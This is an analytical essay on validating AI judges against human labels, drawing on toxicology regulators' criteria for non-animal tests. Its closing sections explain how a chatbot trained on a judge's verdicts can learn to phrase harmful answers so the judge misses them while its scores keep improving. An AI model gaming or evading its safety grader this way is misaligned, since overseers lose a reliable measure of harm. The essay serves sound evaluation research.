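HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, grades answers against criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of its conversations to Japanese healthcare. Two physicians independently judged whether a chatbot's answers met the criteria, the research team settled their disagreements, and nine candidate AI judges graded the same answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, had professionals compare work such as slide decks and spreadsheets by people and AI models, with their sources hidden. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the researchers also trained a model to make the comparisons.

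*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether chatbots abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments, with GPT-4o judging whether they did. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) used a judge to check individual facts in meeting summaries. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used judges to assess formulas that AI models proposed. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) had three judges decide whether the YouTube videos that Gemini 2.5 Pro cites support its claims.

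| Study | Items with human labels | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with people | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues | 997, with 911 used to compare two physicians | Kappa 0.51 | Kappa 0.70 for the best judge | Best judge can grade all the models |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Comparisons from a set of 220 tasks | 71% | 66% | Judge is not a full substitute for experts |
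| Au and Noronha | 152, of which two people labelled 30 | Kappa 0.40 | Kappa 0.51 | Ambiguous labels cause most errors |
| Sood and colleagues | 741 | Kappa 0.79–0.84 | Kappa 0.57–0.76 | Judge's scores are upper bounds |
| Huang and colleagues | 135 per judge | A range across pairs of experts | Kappa 0.77–0.84 | Judges are within the human range |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | 203, of which two people labelled 49 | 88% | 80–95% | Judges are usable but differ in strictness |

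### When a judge matches human agreement

Au and Noronha's comparison rests on the least evidence. Their two annotators agreed on 21 of the 30 items they both labelled, a kappa of 0.395. On the same items, the judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha take this as a sign that errors come mainly from ambiguous labels rather than from systematic failure of the judge.

With 30 items, changing a single verdict moves kappa by about 0.07, so these figures are effectively the same. But a rough 95% confidence interval for the human kappa, which the paper's table omits, runs from 0.06 to 0.73, so people may barely agree on this task, or they may agree much better than the judge does.

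Even a precise match wouldn't show that the judge is accurate, because a judge that is no worse than poor labels can still be poor. This limits what the benchmark can measure. The judge labeled Nemotron 3 Super as giving way on 23% of the 90 questions and Ministral 8B on 87%. A difference that large is probably real even if the judge is noisy. Two settings of GPT-OSS 20B scored 29% and 37%, a difference of only seven questions, which may be due to the judge's errors.

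*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* draws a similar inference about what happened to a chatbot's original claim, even though its judge matched fewer than half of the labels on which both experts agreed for that dimension, compared with 84–96% for the others. Comparing a judge with the labels experts agree on requires no new labels, and Au and Noronha could have run a rough version of this check on their 21 agreed items.

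The second expert in that study labelled without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. This precaution matters because people in the MT-Bench experiment were willing to change about a third of the choices on which they disagreed with GPT-4 after they saw its judgment.

### Comparing like with like

Hisada and colleagues report that all nine judges in their Japanese study scored higher than the agreement between physicians. The judges' balanced F1 ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, and the physicians' was 0.756. F1 combines the share of "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the judge finds, and balanced F1 averages this with the same score for "not met". Both this study and *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, follow HealthBench in using this measure. *LiveMedBench* compares two physicians with each other and with its judge on 50 cases.

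But the judges' scores compare them with the settled labels, which contain fewer errors than one physician's. The simple model from the theory section gives a fairer benchmark. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, so if their errors were independent, each was right about 86% of the time. If the research team then settled every disagreement correctly, about 98% of the final labels are right, and another physician of the same skill would match them about 84% of the time. Four of the nine judges scored slightly above 0.84 and five scored below it. The best judge's 95% interval, 0.826 to 0.874, includes 0.84, so that judge looks about as good as another physician rather than ten points better.

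Huang and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the majority label of five experts, then compared that kappa with the range of kappas between pairs of experts. A judge is "within the range" if its kappa is at least as high as the lowest among the ten pairs. The majority label also gives the judges an advantage, as the settled labels did in the Japanese study. The judges' kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 are good evidence on their own, but comparing them with the human range adds little.

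The GDPval comparison seems fairer because it compares the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The judge's agreement was only 5 points lower. If every comparison had one right answer and there were no ties, the same model would imply that each expert is right about 82% of the time and the judge about 75%, so errors in the labels make the gap look smaller than it is. These numbers support Patwardhan and colleagues' continued recommendation of human grading.

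### Which items people label

In the video study, all three judges gave the same verdict on 87.7% of claims, and each agreed with the annotators 80–95% of the time. Yet their estimates of the share of claims that lacked support ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%. When a problem is rare, estimates of its rate can be very uncertain even if the judges agree on most items.

The choice of items makes this harder to resolve. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello drew about half of their human-labelled claims from those that one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had accepted and half from those it had rejected. In one annotator's sample of 101 claims, this judge missed none of the 46 that the annotator found unsupported. But the judge had accepted only about 50 of the claims in that sample, and finding no mistakes among 50 still allows for an error rate of up to about 6%. Because the judges accepted most of the 11,943 claims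 in the full set, it could contain more wrongly accepted claims than the strictest reading of the sample suggests. A balanced sample is efficient for checking rejections, but researchers need many more accepted items to find out what a judge misses.

Only one person labelled each claim after the first 49. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model's stricter standard for overstatement. A second person's labels for those 12 would have shown whether people also disagreed about them.

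Sood and colleagues examined the direction of their judge's errors. Where the two annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, 87–94% of the judge's errors were facts it wrongly accepted. They therefore treat its scores as upper bounds, which is more useful to a reader than a kappa alone. However, the annotators checked summaries from only one system. If another system's false statements sound more plausible, the judge may wrongly accept a larger share of them, which would make a comparison between the two systems unfair.

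### When the criterion is wrong

Even perfect agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion is right. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that physicians wanted to see. Another set of criteria both rewarded and penalised advice to stop the same medication.

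Translation introduced more errors of this kind. In a case about chest pain, the translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. After the team replaced these with Japan's 119, 48 of the answers met it. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the adapted ones. A judge and a physician who both applied the translated criterion literally would have agreed on every answer while marking down good advice.

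### Known answers and planted errors

Some checks avoid disputed labels by using items whose answers researchers already know. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) studied programs that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, one database's entry for *The Fast and the Furious* may refer to the 2001 film, while the other's refers to the whole series. Existing links between the databases supply the answers, and an LLM judge scores each program's decisions from 0 to 10.

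Researchers can also grade the human raters when the answers are known. The two authors rated 102 pairs without seeing each other's scores and agreed with a kappa of 0.90. But their combined scores were wrong on 9 of the 52 pairs that did not match. Since the two nearly always agreed, they probably shared most of these mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.87 with their combined scores, which would look like near-perfect accuracy without the known answers. Another weakness is that the only human raters were the authors, who knew what the study was meant to show.

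Planting an error is another way to create a known answer. Ravideshik and Kejriwal reversed the decision shown to the judge and left all the evidence unchanged, so a right decision became wrong or a wrong one became right. With the more detailed of two prompts, this moved the judge's score by more than 2 points in 53–99% of pairs. The size of the change doesn't reveal a bias, because a good judge should also change its score when the decision changes. The direction is more informative, because a judge that relied on the evidence would follow the new label in at most about half of the cases. With the shorter prompt, the judges followed it in 70–80% of cases for one program and a dataset with nearly identical names.

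The study's most striking reported result, that judges shown a program's decision often scored wrong decisions above right ones, needs more caution. The researchers created the "no match" decisions by pairing entries at random, so nearly all of them were right, and almost every wrong decision was a "match". The judges usually gave the "no match" decisions higher scores, as a good judge would, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for wrong decisions.

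Answer keys can also be wrong. Coding benchmarks often use tests that programmers wrote for one particular fix, and OpenAI warns that such tests can reject other valid solutions. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their benchmark by inventing the equation behind each simulated experiment. They therefore knew the correct equation, but they still had to decide how much of it a model's formula had recovered, and they used an AI judge for that.

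### Reordering, rewording and changing the judge

A judge's verdict shouldn't depend on irrelevant details, and researchers can test this without labels. When Ravideshik and Kejriwal shuffled the order of the evidence, scores fell by more than 2 points in at most 8% of pairs. When they hid the names in medical databases, scores fell that much in 61–69% of pairs in six of nine conditions. The judges clearly relied on names, but this isn't necessarily a fault, since a person would also find the task harder without them.

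The Japanese medical study provides a natural test of how rewording the criteria affects a judge's verdicts. The judge graded the same answers against two versions of the criteria. It changed 7.3% of its verdicts where the versions were identical and 10.7% where they differed only in how a model had translated them. Rewording therefore added little to the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

That inconsistency also can't explain most of the judge's mistakes. The judge's score of 0.851 implies that it disagreed with the settled labels on roughly 15% of criteria. If a verdict changes 7.3% of the time on a second try, at most about 7% of verdicts can differ from the judge's usual answer by chance. The judge would probably repeat at least half of its disagreements, and a majority vote over several runs wouldn't remove those.

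Researchers can also check whether another judge gives the same results. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for replies that might make users emotionally dependent, such as unprompted flattery or claims to have human experiences. Replacing the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed the models' ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.96).

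This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge, but it is weaker evidence that the judges are right, because models from different companies share many errors. If all three judges missed the same subtle flattery, every model would look better than it is and the ranking might not change. The models' violation rates ranged from 14% to 67%, and a ranking over such a wide range can stay the same despite large errors. The main judge also helped to select the test questions, so the benchmark contains the kinds of violation that this judge recognises.

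### Comparing scores with later decisions

Toxicologists learned about the LLNA's errors by comparing it with human data, and AI evaluators can likewise compare a score with the outcome it is supposed to predict. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether a model's code solves 500 real software problems. These tests are not an AI judge, but as with a judge, a pass may not mean that the work is good. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

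To measure how consistent the maintainers were, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them so. They accepted only 68%. This is a repeat rate like those for the Draize test, and it means that even good code would often fail a second review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the tests' pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

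Dividing by 0.68 is the same as applying the error-rate correction for AI judges with a specificity of 1. It accounts for good code that maintainers reject, but assumes they never accept bad code. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would be corrected to 41% instead of 50%, so the adjustment may overstate the models' performance. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR doesn't include this uncertainty in its own intervals. Even at 54%, the average gap would still be about 15 points.

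METR also checked whether reviewing the same problem several times made the maintainers harsher or more lenient, and found no sign that it did. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI, although they may have guessed. They knew that the code had passed the tests, which could have made them more willing to accept it.

The comparison was less fair to the models in another way, because they had only one attempt, while programmers usually revise their code after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures don't describe current models either. The method can still be used elsewhere, in particular the step of sending already accepted work through the same review.

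### From clear items to contested ones

Many of the maintainers' objections were about code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, and the tests weren't designed to check code quality. Known answers often have this limit, because the parts of a task that are easy to verify may not be the parts people disagree about.

In SciLaws-Bench, the collection of formula problems, anyone can check how well a formula predicts data that the model hasn't seen. But when two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, an AI judge scored the more accurate one higher for scientific validity in only 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Some of the mismatch may be the judge's error, but accurate prediction is clearly a poor substitute for validity here.

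A judge that does well on some items may do poorly on others of the same kind. In the database study, models that matched entries without seeing a program's decision did almost perfectly when names were distinctive, but much worse on the pairs from one program when names were nearly identical. A model can solve the easy pairs by comparing names, so a test made up of such pairs can't show whether it can use other evidence. Contested items are often those on which the obvious clue is missing or misleading.

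Known-answer items are more useful for ruling out judges than for approving them. A judge that accepts planted errors or changes its verdict when the evidence is reordered is unlikely to do well on harder cases, but one that passes may only have learned the easy clues. Researchers can make a pass more meaningful by choosing difficult items, such as different entries with similar names or false statements that sound plausible. When two labels are both reasonable, there is no single right answer to test against, so researchers have to find out what people think.

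## Criteria for accepting a method: toxicology regulators and AI evaluators

After measuring how well an AI judge agrees with people, developers still have to decide whether to use it. Toxicology regulators have written rules for making the same decision about non-animal tests, and these rules include criteria beyond agreement with animal data.

The main international text is OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* of new test methods, published in 2005 and usually called Guidance Document 34. It defines a valid test as one that is reliable and relevant enough for a specific purpose, so no test is valid in general. A test is relevant if it measures or predicts the effect that matters, and accuracy is only one part of relevance. A new method must also produce data at least as useful as the old method's. The OECD wrote these principles for biological tests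 but notes that they "may be applicable to other Test Methods".

In practice, regulators have mostly asked how well a new method predicts animal results. Van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* that regulators often assumed, without checking, that those results were reproducible and relevant to people. The OECD is now revising Guidance Document 34, which covers the validation of methods. One priority is to assess "relevance beyond accuracy", according to the minutes of SACATM (2024), a US advisory committee on alternative tests. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), the programme for a toxicology congress session, gives 2027 as the expected completion date.

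### Five elements and a dispute about prediction

Van der Zalm and colleagues propose five elements for judging a non-animal method. The lead author works for the PETA Science Consortium, which promotes such methods, and the co-authors include staff of the EPA, the OECD and the European Commission.

| Element | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | Which decision the method informs, and how much uncertainty that decision can tolerate |
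| Human biological relevance | That the method reflects human biology, and agrees with human data where these exist |
| Technical characterisation | Reproducibility, accuracy, detection limits and the kinds of chemical the method can handle |
| Data integrity and transparency | That the raw data are sound, and that outsiders can see the protocol and its limits |
| Independent review | That people outside the project have examined the evidence |

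In this framework, comparison with animal data "should not be the default" test of accuracy. Developers who make that comparison should base the target on the animal test's own reproducibility.

ICCVAM, the committee that coordinates 17 US agencies on alternative methods, published similar criteria in 2024 in *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies*. The document's main headings are context of use, biological relevance, technical characterisation, data integrity, information transparency and independent review. Comparison with existing animal methods is one of three topics under biological relevance, along with mechanistic understanding and reference compounds.

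Ryman and Becker (2025), who work for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, list these headings in *Reproduction of the human relevant potency threshold (HRPT) for estrogen receptor alpha*. They argue that a framework also needs a separate step to check whether the method's result predicts the outcome of interest. As an example, they compared the potency of six oestrogen-like substances in cell and rodent tests with their effects on the womb and cervix in people. The three most potent in the cell test caused abnormal growth or cancer, and the other three did not. Ryman and Becker suggest that regulators could screen out weak substances with a potency cutoff as low as one ten-thousandth of a reference oestrogen's potency. Only one of the six, genistein, falls below that lowest cutoff, so the data provide little evidence on whether weaker substances are safe.

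They are right about the separate step, though. A plausible mechanism is a reason to expect a method to work, but someone still has to check that it does. The LLNA measures a real stage in the development of an allergy, yet only human data revealed its apparent false alarms for fat-soluble chemicals.

Experts also disagree about how to establish reliability. In a ring trial, several laboratories test the same chemicals with the same protocol. Van der Zalm and colleagues consider these trials slow and expensive. They would often accept a method that shows good repeatability in one laboratory and transfers to a second, which tests a few chemicals without knowing what they are. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* argues that ring trials are indispensable, because some methods fail only when other laboratories try them.

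### Who decides, and how much error is acceptable

The process of making a method an OECD guideline starts with a formal project proposal. After validation studies, an expert group discusses the results and a draft guideline, and national coordinators comment on the draft in up to three rounds. Once the guideline is adopted, the Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement obliges member countries to accept one another's data from tests that follow it. Regulators can also accept a method that has no guideline if they can use it to answer their question.

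How much error is acceptable depends on how the result will be used. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 chemicals, 100 of them hazardous, with a test that finds 80% of hazardous chemicals and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The test flags 170 chemicals, 80 of them hazardous. That works well if the agency is choosing what to study first, because it can find most of the hazards by examining a sixth of the chemicals. But if a negative result ended the assessment, 20 hazardous chemicals would go on sale as safe. Van der Zalm and colleagues therefore accept more uncertainty for screening than for calculating a safe dose.

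Combining tests also changes the error rate. A SACATM member asked what regulators should conclude from one positive result in a battery of 17 tests for harm to the developing brain. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless chemicals and the errors are independent, 58% of harmless chemicals will get at least one positive result. The developer therefore has to validate the rule for combining the tests as well as each test.

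### Current policy in the United States and Europe

In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance for drug developers, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*. It covers context of use, human relevance, technical characterisation and fitness for purpose. Where a traditional method exists, developers should show that the new one "characterizes risk at least as well as an established method", using measures such as sensitivity and specificity. The draft is not binding. It has no numerical threshold and no advice on what to do when the established method gives variable results.

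That gap makes the comparison difficult. An animal test scored against its own results is always right, so a fair comparison needs a reference that is independent of both methods. Clinical trials can supply one for drugs, but drugs that look dangerous in animals rarely reach a trial, so the human data are of little use for measuring the animal tests' false alarms.

The FDA received 118 comments on the draft, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Industry says FDA's guidance on animal testing alternatives needs work*. The biotechnology company Genentech pointed out that the draft calls validation "critical" but also states that a method does not necessarily need it. Another company, Amgen, asked for benchmarking principles. Advice about variable animal data would belong in those principles.

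EPA's *New Chemicals Program Decision Framework for Hazard Identification of Eye Irritation* goes further by ranking tests on human cells or tissue first, other laboratory tests second and animal tests last. If a suitable human-tissue test finds no irritation, the assessor classes the chemical as non-irritating, even if an old rabbit study found irritation. If the human-tissue test is positive but can't distinguish irritation from corrosion, and there are no other data, the assessor assumes corrosion.

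The EPA bases this ranking partly on the rabbit test's poor reproducibility, which it believes calls the test's relevance to people into question. That inference is too strong, because an unreliable test isn't necessarily irrelevant. The process also still relies on rabbit data, since toxicologists measured the accuracy of many of the preferred tests against historical rabbit results.

European law still relies heavily on animal tests for complex effects. Schmeisser, Miccoli and colleagues (2023) explain in *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology* that the EU's chemicals law, REACH, specifies particular animal studies for these effects. A company may submit other evidence if it is adequate for classifying the chemical. However, the classification criteria refer to human data or accepted test methods, and the accepted methods for these effects are animal studies, so a set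 of cell tests can hardly ever qualify. For skin allergy, REACH already calls for non-animal data. The European Commission has a roadmap for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessment, and EPAA, a partnership between the Commission and industry, is redirecting several of its projects to support the roadmap.

International regulators have been more explicit than the FDA about variable animal data. *Standardisation of defined approaches for skin sensitisation testing to support regulatory use* (Casati, Aschberger and colleagues, 2017) lists criteria for defined approaches to skin allergy that representatives of more than 20 authorities discussed in 2016. Under one criterion, a new approach need not predict the animal test's results better than repeating the animal test would. This is a fair limit on what regulators may demand, although a very accurate method can exceed it.

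Van der Zalm and colleagues suggest another way to allow for variability when the result is a dose. An evaluator calculates a confidence interval around the animal result and counts any prediction inside it as agreement. This can be very lenient. Repeat-dose studies have a typical spread of about half a log unit, so the 95% interval around a result of 10 mg/kg per day would run from about 1 to 95. A prediction could be wrong by a factor of nine and still count as agreement. A less reliable reference widens the interval and makes the test easier to pass, as happens with a margin that widens when human raters disagree.

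### Would dropping the animal benchmark remove a safeguard?

The case for caution is that animal testing has protected people fairly well. Schmeisser and colleagues, who want to replace it eventually, acknowledge this. A 90-day rat study examines all the main organs of a living animal, so it can detect effects that nobody expected. A set of cell tests can reveal harm only in the tissues and biological pathways its designers chose to include. If regulators also stop comparing the results with animal studies, they may not notice harms that the cell tests miss.

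Defenders of the new methods reply that animal testing is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Many animal tests became standard without formal validation, and tests on rats can miss effects that occur only in people. For many chemicals, the new methods would not remove any safeguard, because thousands are on the European market without adequate data and animal tests are too slow and expensive to fill the gap.

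Some direct evidence on protection also comes from a study of pharmaceuticals, described by Karmaus and colleagues, that compared estimates of a harmful dose with the doses that actually harmed people. Estimates from rodent studies had to be divided by at least 100 to be protective for at least 95% of the drugs, compared with only 10 for estimates from human-based laboratory methods.

This shows that the laboratory estimates were lower, and so more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate. A method that estimated a tiny harmful dose for every substance would need no safety factor but would be useless. To compare the two kinds of method fairly, researchers would also have to report how far the final limits fell below the real harmful doses.

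The reply is convincing for skin allergy, where human data exist, and reasonable for eye irritation, where the relevant tissue is known and accessible. It is much weaker for damage that develops over months in an organ nobody thought to test. In those cases, regulators should drop the animal comparison only if they have another way to find out whether the new method is wrong, such as a set of substances known to have poisoned people.

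### Official guidance on AI judges

AI evaluation has no counterpart to the OECD system, in which governments agree on a method and then accept each other's results. NIST, the US standards institute, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists validity and reliability among the features of trustworthy AI, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. Developers can show compliance by following a 2025 code of practice, under which evaluations should be rigorous and reproducible. None of the three documents sets a minimum level of agreement with people, or any other pass mark, for an AI judge.

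Individual research groups set their own standards for accepting AI judges, and they share no common kappa threshold or replacement-test margin. Benchmark developers usually choose the criterion, collect the data and announce the result for their own judges. An OECD expert group would not let a company do this for its own toxicity test.

### A validation file for an AI judge

The file below extrapolates from the toxicology criteria to an invented judge that labels chatbot answers as harmful or harmless. No standard requires such a file.

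| Element | Entry for the invented judge |
|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | Selects answers for human review. Must find at least 90% of harmful answers and flag at most 5% of harmless ones. The evaluator set both limits before seeing any labels. |
| Relevance | "Harmful" means that the answer gives working instructions for causing serious injury. When the evaluator added a polite safety warning to 100 harmful answers, the judge changed its verdict on two. |
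| Technical characterisation | Found 190 of 200 harmful answers and flagged 24 of 800 harmless ones. A second team, working only from the written protocol, got the same verdict on 98% of answers. Tested in English only. |
| Data integrity and transparency | Includes every specialist's labels, the exact model version and prompt, and the results of four other prompts that the evaluator tried and rejected. |
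| Independent review | A team with no stake in the chatbot collected and labelled 200 new answers and ran the judge on them. |

The reference labels need their own entry under technical characterisation. Three specialists labelled each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, and could flag answers that reasonable people might label either way. The file reports how often the specialists agreed and gives the judge's results on the disputed answers separately. An outside specialist then rechecks the judge's apparent errors and a random sample of its apparent successes, because rechecking only the errors would inflate the score.

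The limits apply to the 95% confidence intervals, so that a judge is unlikely to pass by luck in a small sample. The interval for the share of harmful answers found is about 91% to 97%, above the 90% limit. If the judge had found 186 of the 200, or 93%, the interval would have started just below 89% and the judge would have failed. The interval for the share of harmless answers flagged is about 2.0% to 4.4%, within the 5% limit.

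Whether these results are good enough depends on the use. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, then out of 100,000 answers the judge will flag 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 2,970 harmless ones. Reviewers can read those 3,920 answers instead of all 100,000 and see 95% of the harmful ones. But a developer who reported the share of flagged answers as the rate of harm would publish 3.9% instead of 1%. The approval in the file should therefore cover using the judge to select answers for review, but exclude using its uncorrected verdicts to report the rate of harm.

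### Where the comparison with toxicology breaks down

A chemical's effect on human eyes is a matter of fact, but some ratings, such as how funny or helpful an answer is, depend only on human opinion. For these ratings, the relevance entry has to specify whose opinion the judge is supposed to predict and show that the raters are a fair sample of those people.

Many labels combine a question of fact with a question of values. A chemist can determine whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison would work. Whether the chatbot should discuss the subject with a student is a question of values, and a panel can report only its members' opinions. Asking for separate labels lets the evaluator test the judge against facts on the first question and against opinion on the second.

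AI judges also change much faster than laboratory tests, because an AI company may update or withdraw the model behind a judge within months, while a laboratory can follow the same protocol for years. To handle the same problem with AI tools in toxicology, Kopańska and Hartung propose in *Next generation validation for next generation risk assessment* (2026) that developers set acceptance criteria in advance, track versions and define which changes require a new review. Hartung also helped develop RASAR, which would be subject to such rules.

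For a judge, the simplest check is to run every new version on the same labelled answers. Suppose an update to the invented judge misses 12 harmful answers that the old version found and finds two that the old version missed, for a total of 180 out of 200. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The new version also no longer meets the 90% limit. The evaluator needs to keep the test answers private because a new model may have been trained on published ones. Toxicology software has the same problem, though tests on mice do not.

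The largest difference is that a chemical's toxicity doesn't change when regulators adopt a new method, whereas developers often train a chatbot on a judge's verdicts, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the judge accepts.

This can ruin a validation even if the judge stays the same and the chatbot doesn't learn to evade it. In the example with 100,000 answers, the judge catches 950 harmful answers and misses 50. Suppose training eliminates nine tenths of the kind it catches and none of the kind it misses. The chatbot then gives only 145 harmful answers, which is an improvement, but the judge catches just 95 of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 66%, far below the limit in its file. If the chatbot also learns to phrase harmful answers in ways that the judge misses, sensitivity will fall further while the judge's results show steady improvement.

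A validation file should state whether developers trained the graded system using this judge or a similar one. If they did, the judge's earlier accuracy figures no longer apply. Using another company's model as the judge in the final evaluation helps only partly, because AI judges share many errors. The evaluator also needs new human labels on the trained system's answers, including a large random sample of those the judge accepted.
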